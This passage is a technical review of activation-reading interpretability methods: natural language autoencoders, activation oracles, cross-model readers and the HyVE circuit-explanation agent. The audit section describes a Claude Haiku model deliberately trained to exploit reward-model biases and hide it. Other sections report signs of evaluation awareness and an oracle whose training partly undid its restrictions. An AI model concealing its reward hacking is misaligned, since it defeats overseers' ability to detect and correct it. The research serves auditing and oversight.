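Both parts start as copies of the target model, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because it has not been trained on middle-layer activations in place of words. Training therefore begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads short texts and writes down what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. Transluce's explainer also got its initial training data from a general model.

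Training then switches from the summaries to reinforcement learning. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each one back into an activation. Each description's reward is the negative squared error between the original activation and the reconstruction. Training makes the better descriptions in each group more likely, while a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far from its starting point. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time.

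The researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from the mean and the average squared error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The warm start alone typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and full training gives 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours. That is over six times the GPU time used to train the oracle for Llama-3.3-70B, a model more than twice as large.

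### What autoencoders found in audits

Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to misbehave. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores their answers. The altered Haiku was trained on text about a fictitious Oxford study of 52 things that reward models supposedly score highly, such as chocolate in recipes. It learned to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to work out why the model behaved strangely.

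According to Anthropic, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder but no access to the altered model's training data. Without an autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got Haiku to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models. The autoencoder had started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights already contained the fictitious study. The choice of layer also mattered, because descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models. The autoencoder helped the agent find the cause of the odd behaviours but did not significantly increase the number the agent discovered.

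A success rate of 15% is low, but the tool has been useful on real models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before any obvious clue in the prompt. Researchers therefore suspected that some training examples were faulty because someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

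The reconstructor can also be used to test a description by experiment. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and altered related words throughout the description, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two resulting activations to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the intervention worked only about half the time. The description had therefore captured something that affected the model's choice of words.

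In other tests, descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected an evaluation on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can check these percentages directly, but they tended to fall when researchers made the test prompts more realistic, as one would expect if they measured real suspicion.

### Accurate reconstruction from false descriptions

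Autoencoders' descriptions can also contain false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text, which are easy to verify, and found that a substantial share were false. That share stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations. For example, one description for a text on Korean royal history cited a real chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Claims about the model's reasoning could be false in the same way and are much harder to check, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

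Training only requires that a description let the reconstructor recover the activation, so the description need not be true. If a verbalizer wrote "sailing" whenever the target model was processing tax law, and never otherwise, the reconstructor could learn that "sailing" stands for tax law and reproduce the activation well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this argument in general terms, distinguishing text that contains enough information to identify an activation from text that describes it faithfully.

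*How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced Claude's warm-start summaries with implausible statements and then trained an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as one with a normal start, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A high fraction of variance explained (FVE) is therefore poor evidence that the descriptions are right. Much of the descriptions' plausibility comes from the frontier model that wrote the warm-start summaries.

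Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the verbalizer was not encoding information in its exact choice of words. But a false description can also survive translation. If the verbalizer used "sailing" to stand for tax law, the reconstructor would still recover tax law from the French word for sailing.

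Later work suggests that too much training on reconstruction can make the descriptions less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed autoencoders for Qwen3-8B through 500 rounds of training. Performance improved on every test in the first 100 rounds. After that, it kept improving on some tests, such as finding secret words, but declined on others, such as showing how the model had solved a mathematics problem. Reconstruction improved throughout.

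Bazzani and Mossing then added 50 rounds in which a judge model rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate. The only notable drawback was that the descriptions mentioned concepts the researchers had inserted less often. Judging the claims throughout training worked badly because the descriptions became vague and hedged.

### The text-reconstruction objection

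A more basic objection to both kinds of reader is that their answers may reveal nothing about the target model. Activations contain a lot of information about the text the target model has just read, so a reader could recover that text and answer from it using its own general knowledge. In that case, a researcher could just as well give the text to an ordinary chatbot.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, began by testing readers on questions that earlier researchers had used to show that readers work, such as which currency a country uses. A LatentQA reader based on Llama-3.1-8B answered 64% correctly from the activations, the same share as an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text. The team then trained another model to turn activations back into text and gave the recovered text to an ordinary Llama.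 When the text was recovered from the activations for every token, Llama's answers were about as accurate as the reader's on most of the six kinds of question. The questions therefore could not show whether a reader had learned anything about the target model beyond its input text.

The next experiment used facts that only the target model knew. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on biographies of imaginary people and then asked a reader about someone's country, favourite food and four other attributes. The text given to the target contained the person's name but not the answer. In one version the attributes were typical for someone with that name, in a second the researchers shuffled them, and in a third they invented both the names and the attributes. The average scores over the six attributes were:

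| Facts the target model learned | Text-only model | LatentQA reader |
|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | 15% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 4% |
| Entirely invented | 0% | 0% |

The reader did well only when it could guess from the name. When it was given activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. Li and colleagues then taught a reader a set of invented facts and gave it activations from a target model that had never seen them. A faithful reader would never have given the invented answers, but this one gave them 27% of the time on average because it was answering from its own memory.

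The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they appear, because the facts may barely have been present in the activations. In a related test, linear probes found the attributes only 18% to 38% of the time, about as often as the readers did. The 27% is harder to dismiss because it came from a target model with nothing to find.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their own set of imaginary people. Untrained copies of the open models scored about 5%, and oracles with the full range of training data scored about 14%. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The name alone gives no clue to the shuffled facts, so some of the information must have come from the activations. The open-model oracles still got most answers wrong.

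Secret-word games give clearer evidence that a verbalizer can do more than recover the input text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran the same text through three fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a different secret word. The same verbalizer, trained only on the original model, gave a different answer for each version, which it could not have done by recovering the text alone.

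Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, when a book was written and the native language of an essay's author, using either the document itself or an autoencoder's descriptions of a few of Qwen's own activations. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions under almost all of the 32 phrasings of the questions. The activations evidently contained conclusions that Qwen did not reach when asked. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so a researcher who already has a frontier model may not need the autoencoder for questions like these.

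Other results support the objection. Jakkli and colleagues found identical short phrases that Qwen3-32B had written both when a problem was complete and when it lacked a key fact. The model's internal state should have differed between the two situations, but the oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. Bauer and colleagues included a similar test in AObench and report a significant improvement with their training changes. But they also once trained a model on the same tasks with all the preceding text and no activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They consider that result too uncertain to count as strong evidence.

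If it held up, readers would still be useful for finding out whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, or for auditing a model that differs from the reader. But they would be no better at monitoring what the target is doing than an ordinary model reading the text. The experiments with secret words and imaginary people show that readers can report information that is absent from the input. Any given answer still may not come from the activation, so it is essential to compare the reader with a text-only copy of the model.

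### Readers as large as their targets

An activation reader has a narrower job than a chatbot, but it is at least as large as the model it reads. An oracle contains all of its target's original weights plus an adapter. An autoencoder's verbalizer has the same architecture as its target, and the reconstructor adds most of another copy, about two-thirds of the layers in Anthropic's main experiments. The 8-billion-parameter readers are small only because their targets are. Only someone with access to a frontier model's weights can build such a reader for it.

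Researchers start from a copy of the target model because its layers already process the same kind of activations. Karvonen and colleagues also cite evidence that a model explains its own computations better than a different model does. A reader trained on the original model often works on fine-tuned versions too, so an auditor can use one reader for many variants. A reader usually has to be as large as its target, but the 4-billion-parameter reader in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses a trained adapter to translate activations from larger models. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* does something similar with a linear map between two models.

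What else such a reader can still do matters for safety. No published study appears to have measured this by giving an activation reader the same tests of coding, science or dangerous knowledge before and after its training. The model card for *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, a verbalizer that anyone can download, describes it and its partner model as "not useful as general-purpose language models" and says fine-tuning has entirely repurposed them. That may be true of how they respond to ordinary prompts, but the card gives no test results, and a model that no longer chats normally may still have most of its knowledge. Anyone who can remove an oracle's adapter gets the original model back.

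The closest measurements come from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), in which researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour, a different task from reading activations. They tested the models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.3% | 69.7% |
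| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.6% | 68.5% |

Training for a narrow interpretability task can therefore leave general knowledge nearly intact. Activation readers might lose more of it, especially verbalizers, whose training changes all of their weights.

Jakkli and colleagues report some informal evidence from the oracles themselves. They asked one about politically sensitive subjects that the original Qwen model tends to avoid or misrepresent. The oracle revealed more without activations in its prompt than with them. They concluded that the training had partly undone the original model's restrictions. The oracle could evidently still draw on the original model's knowledge.

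## Whether a small model can explain a larger or different one

Most activation readers start as copies of the models they read. Whether a smaller model could replace them depends on how much of their ability comes from starting as copies.

### The privileged access hypothesis

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested what they call the privileged access hypothesis. It holds that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. The target was Llama-3.1-8B, and the team fine-tuned five explainers for it:

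- Llama-3.1-8B itself
- Llama-3-8B, its close predecessor
- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions
- Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another company
- Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model from the same family

Each explainer learned to produce a feature's Neuronpedia description when given the feature's direction in place of a word in its prompt. The target model did not change, so "explaining itself" means a fine-tuned copy explains the original.

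An activation has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B but 8,192 in Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers therefore added a projection, a matrix that converts the target's numbers into a list the explainer can accept, and trained it together with the explainer. They did the same for Qwen3-8B. These matrices started out random. For the 70B model, the team also tried a projection that they had first trained on web text to minimize

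‖h_E − Π h_T‖

where h_T is the target's activation at some point in the text, h_E is the 70B model's own activation at the same point, and Π is the projection. With this pre-training, the 70B model received inputs that already resembled its own activations.

### A larger explainer that did worse

The team tested the explainers on held-out features and on two kinds of input absent from the training data: full activations, and the difference between the activations for two similar sentences. The table gives simulator scores (the correlation between predicted and true activations), multiplied by 100.

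| Explainer | Features | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
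| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five attempts | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

On features, the 70B model with the pre-trained projection did as well as the target's own copy. On full activations, both versions of the 70B model did worse than reusing the description of the most similar training feature. The random projection had been trained only on features, while the other had been pre-trained to convert full activations. That pre-training closed more than half of the gap between the 70B model and the target's copy. The team trained the 70B model only with a LoRA adapter, but this is unlikely to be the cause of the gap, because a copy of the target trained the same way scored 50.6.

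These results count against the idea that a bigger explainer is always better, but they do not show that a small model can explain a large one. The 70B model did worse because the target's activations did not match its own, and a small explainer would have the same problem. No explainer in the study was much smaller than its target. The target's activations would also have to be compressed to fit a smaller explainer. A matrix that turns 8,192 numbers into 4,096 has to discard at least half of the possible directions, while one that turns 4,096 into 8,192 need not lose any.

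The target's copy also needed much less training data. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the full set, it reached 89% of its final score on full activations. With the same number, Qwen3-8B reached 46% of its own final score, which was less than half the copy's. An explainer unlike its target therefore performs worse and also costs more to train, because good descriptions are expensive to produce.

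### Close relatives and copies

Llama-3-8B explained Llama-3.1-8B almost exactly as well as Llama-3.1-8B explained itself, so the advantage is not limited to strict copies. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that it depends on how similar the two models' activations are. They ran the same texts through the target and each explainer, and measured how closely the target's features followed the same pattern in both. The correlation was 94% for Llama-3-8B, 89% for the Instruct version and 54% for the 70B model with its pre-trained projection. For Qwen3-8B it was 0.1%, but that figure appears to come from activations without any projection. If so, it shows only that Qwen arranges its activations differently, and Qwen may still represent the same things.

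The explainer's general ability matters too. When the team repeated part of the experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the target, a judge model scored how well each explainer's descriptions matched the reference descriptions. A copy of the target scored 43%, while the instruction-tuned version of Gemma scored 57%, although its activations presumably differed from the target's. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34%, barely more than the 32% from reusing the description of the most similar training feature.

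### Predicting the results of experiments

Li, Guo and colleagues also trained explainers to predict the outcomes of two kinds of experiment. In activation patching, researchers run the target on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" and replace one of its activations with the corresponding one from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the answer changes from "France" and, if so, to what. In input ablation, the target answers a multiple-choice question with a hint, and the explainer predicts what the target would answer without the hint. The scores are percentages of completely correct predictions.

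| Target | Explainer | Activation patching | Input ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |

On both tasks, each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. Without training, neither model got more than 9% right on either task, even when explaining itself.

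Much of this advantage does not come from reading activations. Input ablation involves no activations, because the explainer sees only the question and the hint. In activation patching, the researchers also trained explainers without the inserted activation. When explaining themselves this way, Qwen3-8B still scored 59.9 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.2, each higher than the other model's score with the activation. A copy probably does well partly because it would respond to the text as the target would, an advantage that translating activations cannot give a different model.

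Frontier models show a smaller advantage of this kind when they explain their decisions in words. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain their answers. A second model then predicted, with and without the explanation, what the first would decide about a patient who differed in one or two details. The score is the share of the second model's errors that the explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 80% to 87%, for example, the score is 35%.

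The team then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision. Scores fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from starting values of 30% to 36%. These substitutes therefore kept roughly 90% of the benefit, and using stronger models from other families did not eliminate the drop. The substitutes all came from the three best models in each family, so the experiment does not show how well a small explainer would do.

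In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) warn against treating such advantages as introspection. A model uses its internal states for every task, including judging whether a film review is positive, so using them is not evidence that it monitors them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable. One study it cites found that models predict their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their output is) no better than they predict another model's.

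When choosing a backbone, it matters more why a copy of the target model has an advantage than what that advantage is called. If the copy reads activations well mainly because they are in a familiar form, a good enough translation could let a different model read them well too.

### A small decoder with an adapter

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* describes a reader that uses such a translation. An adapter converts the target model's activations, and a separate decoder model answers questions about them. Most of the experiments use Qwen3-4B as the decoder.

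The adapter takes a single activation, such as the 4,096 numbers from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and expands it into eight lists of 2,560 numbers, the length Qwen3-4B uses. It then mixes these lists in 64 different ways and puts the 64 results at the start of the decoder's prompt, in the same form as word embeddings. Because the adapter expands the activation, it does not have to discard information to fit a smaller model, as a single projection from 4,096 numbers to 2,560 would. The adapter has about 241 million trainable parameters, and each layer of each target model needs its own adapter.

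Training has two stages. In the first, the decoder stays fixed while the adapter learns to give it the information it needs to reproduce the text the target read, up to the point where the activation was taken. This stage uses about 469,000 short texts, most no longer than 64 tokens. In the second stage, the researchers train the adapter further, together with a LoRA adapter on the decoder, using about 950,000 questions and answers about the texts. A typical question is "What was this person's profession?" Leaving out the first stage made the results worse.

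A decoder trained on one target can also be reused for another by training only a new activation adapter. With Llama-3.1-8B as the new target, this lowered the score only moderately. The method can save computing time because researchers record the activations in advance and don't need to keep the target in memory. Reading Gemma-3-12B with the 4B decoder took 11.6 GPU-hours per pass through the second-stage data, compared with 26.5 with Gemma-3-12B as its own decoder. In principle, a company could give an outside group recorded activations instead of a model's weights, although the activations could reveal much of the text.

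The table shows two measures of how closely the answers match the reference answers. ROUGE-L measures how much the two share the same words in the same order. BERTScore uses another language model to compare meanings, so paraphrases also score well.

| Decoder | Target | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
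| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.296 | 0.388 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | 0.269 | 0.355 |
| Qwen3-4B | Yi-1.5-34B | 0.299 | 0.377 |

The 4B decoder scored highest on the largest target, Yi-1.5-34B, which has more than eight times as many parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, its BERTScore was within 0.01 of that of Llama's own copy, and the difference could be due to chance. Larger decoders generally did better, but going from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters helped more than going from 4 to 14 billion. The 8B decoder beat the 4B one on ROUGE-L and tied with it on BERTScore. Taken at face value, these results suggest that a small model can read a much larger one with little loss.

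### What overlap scores miss

Scores based on matching words are a poor guide to whether a short answer is right. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If P is the share of the answer's words in that sequence and R is the share of the reference's words in it, the score is

2PR / (P + R)

One question asked which part of Osaka a place was in. The decoder wrote "the Kita-ku district", but the reference answer was "Nishinari-ku". The standard scoring software splits words at hyphens, so both texts contain "ku". That matches one of the decoder's four words and one of the two in the reference, which gives a precision of 0.25, a recall of 0.5 and a score of 0.33. Another question asked what type of church an organization was. The decoder wrote "Catholic church", and the reference was "a Latin Church diocese of the Catholic Church". Precision is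 1, recall is 0.25 and the score is 0.4. The wrong answer therefore scored almost as high as the one that was incomplete but basically correct.

Longer answers have a similar problem. For a text about growing demand for solid-state drives, one answer described growing demand for measurement instruments. The answer scored 0.77 because the two sentences were otherwise nearly the same. BERTScore depends less on exact words, but it can also give a high score to an answer with the right general subject and the wrong facts.

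Two judge models checked a sample of 50 answers for each type of question against the source texts. For questions about facts, they judged the topic at least partly right in 64% to 70% of answers, but the details at least partly right in only 24% to 30%. When the question asked for the gist of a text, the details were at least partly right in only 4% to 6%. The graded answers appear to come from Qwen3-4B reading its own activations, which should be easier than reading those of a 34B model. An average BERTScore of 0.37 is therefore compatible with getting most of the details wrong.

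The answers depended on the activations. When the researchers removed the adapter's output but kept the decoder's training, the decoder did much worse on facts and gist, although it could still answer many classification questions. But every reference answer came from the source text, and the first training stage trained the adapter to help recover that text. The text-reconstruction objection therefore applies here too, and even a perfect score would not show that the reader can identify the target's conclusions, plans or knowledge.

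### Reconciling the two results

Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B as the target and a Qwen model as an outside reader, but got very different results. In the study by Li, Guo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored less than half as much as a copy of the target on full activations. With the adapter from *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, the smaller Qwen3-4B scored almost as well as the target's copy.

The training probably explains part of the difference. The adapter was trained on hundreds of thousands of full activations and tested on the same kind of input. Li, Guo and colleagues trained their explainers on features, then tested them on full activations to see whether the skill carried over. When they tested on features, as in training, their outside explainers scored much closer to the target's copy. The scores also measure different things. A simulator score rises when a description predicts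 where a direction will be active across many texts, while an overlap score rises when an answer resembles a sentence about one text. A reader could recover the topic of a passage and still be unable to say what a particular direction represents.

In the studies, early training in translating activations helped, and a copy of the target model was at least slightly better as a decoder than a different model. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, the copy's advantage was most consistent on specific facts. Switching to a different model had less effect on classification and gist.

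Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained Mistral's Ministral-8B to answer questions from Llama-3.1-8B's activations without a dedicated adapter. It averaged 8% on their six kinds of question, compared with 61% for a Llama reader using the same layer.

There are good reasons to think translation can work between some models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, found that small and large models represent information in similar ways. A linear map with an added constant could carry probes and steering directions from one model to another. It could also transfer a sparse autoencoder from a small model to a large one. Using the transferred autoencoder as a starting point reduced the compute needed to train one for the large model by up to 50%.

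Not every pair of models is compatible, however. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, first checked whether a linear map into Llama-3.2-3B's activations could match each activation to the right text out of 4,096. Some candidate models succeeded at least 90% of the time and the rest no more than 5%. A single set of probes worked about as well on five compatible models, of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, as probes trained for each model separately. This result is not evidence about the models that failed the first check.

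A model may be unable to use translated activations even when they closely match its own. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports translated activations with a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the receiving model's own, where 1 means the same direction. Inserting them did not improve the receiving model's answers. The experiment covered only one pair of models and one kind of task.

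### A test with a real gap in capability

Neither study tests the case that matters most for replacing a frontier model, in which the target can do something the reader cannot. Suppose a 34-billion-parameter target can solve certain mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter reader cannot. Researchers could record the target's activations before it writes an answer and ask the reader to predict the answer. The reader could not work out the answer from the problem alone, so a correct prediction would be evidence that it had read the target's activations.

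Such a test would need three comparisons. A copy of the reader given only the text would show how much it can infer without the activations. Giving the reader activations from a different problem would show whether it had only learned which answers are common. A reader built from the target would show how much the smaller one misses. The smaller reader would also have to be trained on problems that are not in the test, so that it could not have memorized the answers.

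Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest a related design that uses inputs to which the two models give different answers. If the reader switches to the target's answer when given the target's activations, it is probably reading them. Researchers could also use a secret-word game, training the large target to conceal a word and testing whether a small reader trained on the original version can name it.

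*VERS* (2026) contains the closest existing test. It takes a natural language autoencoder built for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and applies it unchanged to larger models, using maps to translate their activations into the small model's form and back. The autoencoder's reconstructions explained 63% of the variance in activations from its own model, 33% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 39% for a 30-billion-parameter model. The maps alone, without the conversion to text, reached 58% and 69% on the larger models. Most of the loss therefore came from putting the larger models' activations into words.

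The researchers then chose about 964 points between paragraphs where the small model and a larger one were given the same text but differed in how likely they were to start expressing doubt. If the autoencoder could detect what was specific to the larger model, its descriptions of the two models should have differed in the same direction. The descriptions were mostly about the text and differed in that direction only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.19 for the 8B model and 0.07 to 0.12 for the 30B model, where 1 would mean the rankings matched exactly.

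The way researchers train maps between models may contribute to this. The pre-trained projection for Llama-3.1-70B, for example, learned to predict the explainer's own activation on the same text. A map trained this way from a large model to a small one learns to produce what the small model would have computed. The training doesn't reward it for preserving anything that only the large model computed, which is the information an auditor would most want.

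## How small and frontier models compare as interpretability agents

An interpretability agent has to collect its own evidence, whereas a model that describes a feature or an activation is given it. The agent repeatedly observes, forms a hypothesis, runs an experiment and revises. A mistake at one step can spoil every later step, so a weak underlying model may do much more harm in an agent than in a single description.

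MAIA, the early agent for vision models, already worked in this loop, saving each experiment's result to include in the next prompt. According to Atkinson and Feucht, its developers tested it on artificial neurons with known answers. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to those of an earlier one-step method and slightly preferred them to explanations written by people. FIND, a 2023 benchmark, also scores open-ended descriptions, but of black-box functions. Both deal with one neuron or function at a time. More recently, researchers have asked agents to explain circuits, which are groups of components inside a model that together carry out a task.

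### Circuits with known answers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from 84 small transformers. Earlier researchers had made each transformer by compiling a short program for a task such as counting or sorting, then retraining the result so that its weights looked more natural while each component kept its job. Khan and colleagues could therefore read what each of 163 components does from the original programs. The components are 120 MLPs, which process each token separately, and 43 attention heads, which move information between tokens.

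One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "c, x, a" it gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP in the first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks.

The agent, called HyVE, sees examples of inputs and outputs and a list of the circuit's components, but not the program. It works through each component in three steps:

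1. It plans a measurement, writes and runs Python code for it, and summarizes the result.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about what the component does.
3. It plans and runs an experiment that alters the component's activations, then decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. If not, it returns to step 2.

HyVE has five attempts per stage to get its code to run and can try three hypotheses per component. If no hypothesis passes, it keeps the last one. After finishing every component, it gives each a tag and a one-sentence description, then states what task the whole circuit performs.

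HyVE, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its backbone, found that the first-layer MLP in the "x" program had nearly the same output for "a", "b" and "c" but a very different one for "x". It hypothesized that the MLP detects "x" and tested this by replacing the MLP's output at an "x" with its output for a "c". The replacement produced about 97% of the expected change in the answer.

### Similar tags, very different explanations

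Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with three frontier models from early 2026 and with Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight coding model that activates about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted. On a sample, their grades agreed well with those of human annotators.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
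|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tag for a component | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the whole task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Qwen's tags look almost as good as the others', but the tags are easy to guess. There are five: indicator, mapper, combiner, aggregator and router. The commonest is "mapper", for a component that transforms each token's value separately, and it is right for 72 of the 163 components. Always guessing it would score

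72 / 163 ≈ 0.44

A slightly better guesser would also use the component's name, which shows whether it is an MLP or an attention head. In this benchmark every mapper is an MLP, and 32 of the 43 attention heads are aggregators, which combine values from several tokens. Guessing "mapper" for every MLP and "aggregator" for every attention head would score

(72 + 32) / 163 ≈ 0.64

without running a single experiment. Qwen's 0.67 is barely above this. Claude's 0.79 covers about 42% of the distance from 0.64 to a perfect score, and Qwen's covers about 9%. In repeated runs on 31 of the circuits, Qwen even matched Gemini on tags, with 0.75 against 0.76, but described only 29% of the tasks correctly, compared with Gemini's 86%.

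The scores for whole tasks have a different weakness, because an agent that is good at puzzles can often infer the task from the examples alone. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with the same Claude model but no set procedure. It described as many tasks correctly as HyVE did, although in 4 of the 31 cases it never loaded the target model, and in another 12 it only observed the model without intervening. Qwen may therefore have scored lower on whole tasks partly because it is worse at solving puzzles. The component descriptions are better evidence about interpretability, and Qwen's score on them was about half that of the weakest frontier model.

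These results come from one small model, Qwen3-Coder, which was not fine-tuned for the work. It is also a 2025 model, older than the three models it was compared with, so size is not the only difference between them.

### Weak hypotheses and weaker tests

More of Qwen's code ran than GPT-5.4's, so coding errors do not explain Qwen's low scores. All four backbones made similar programming mistakes, such as mismatched array shapes and misused library functions.

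Qwen's problems begin when it forms a hypothesis. For 17 components, one of the researchers checked whether each backbone's hypothesis followed from its own observation. Sixteen of the 17 hypotheses from each frontier model followed fully, compared with only 7 of Qwen's. In the other 10, Qwen made a valid but general observation and then added details it had no evidence for, such as roles for particular neurons.

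In one example of this kind of mistake from the benchmark, an agent studied an MLP that detected words common in spam. The agent concluded that the MLP combined information from earlier tokens to find spam patterns at specific positions, but it had seen only that the MLP was strongly active at every position and that a few neurons produced most of the activity. It then planned to alter the MLP's output on spam words and silence one neuron, but these tests could not show whether the MLP used earlier tokens.

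Planning experiments was Qwen's weakest step. Two annotators scored each model's plans for the same 17 components from 0 to 2, where 1 meant an indirect or incomplete test of the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. The annotators often disagreed, so the order of the frontier models is uncertain. But Qwen also came last when two language models graded every plan in the benchmark.

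If a backbone's experiments do not test its hypotheses, removing them should make little difference. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE again without the observation step and then without the validation step:

| Correct descriptions of the whole task | Full loop | No observation | No validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
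| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Validation added 14 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Claude, but only 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments but could not run many of them because nearly half its code failed. The better library functions that Khan and colleagues recommend should therefore help GPT-5.4 a good deal. They would help Qwen less, because it often chose the wrong experiment.

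The missing skill also matters for safety because designing an experiment that could prove a hypothesis wrong is useful in almost any kind of AI research. A small agent with this skill would be better at interpretability but also closer to the general research assistant that worried Leike.

### A circuit in an ordinary model

Khan and colleagues also tested HyVE on ten components of Llama-3-8B that look important for adding three numbers, deliberately including some that are redundant. They left Qwen out because of its results on the main benchmark.

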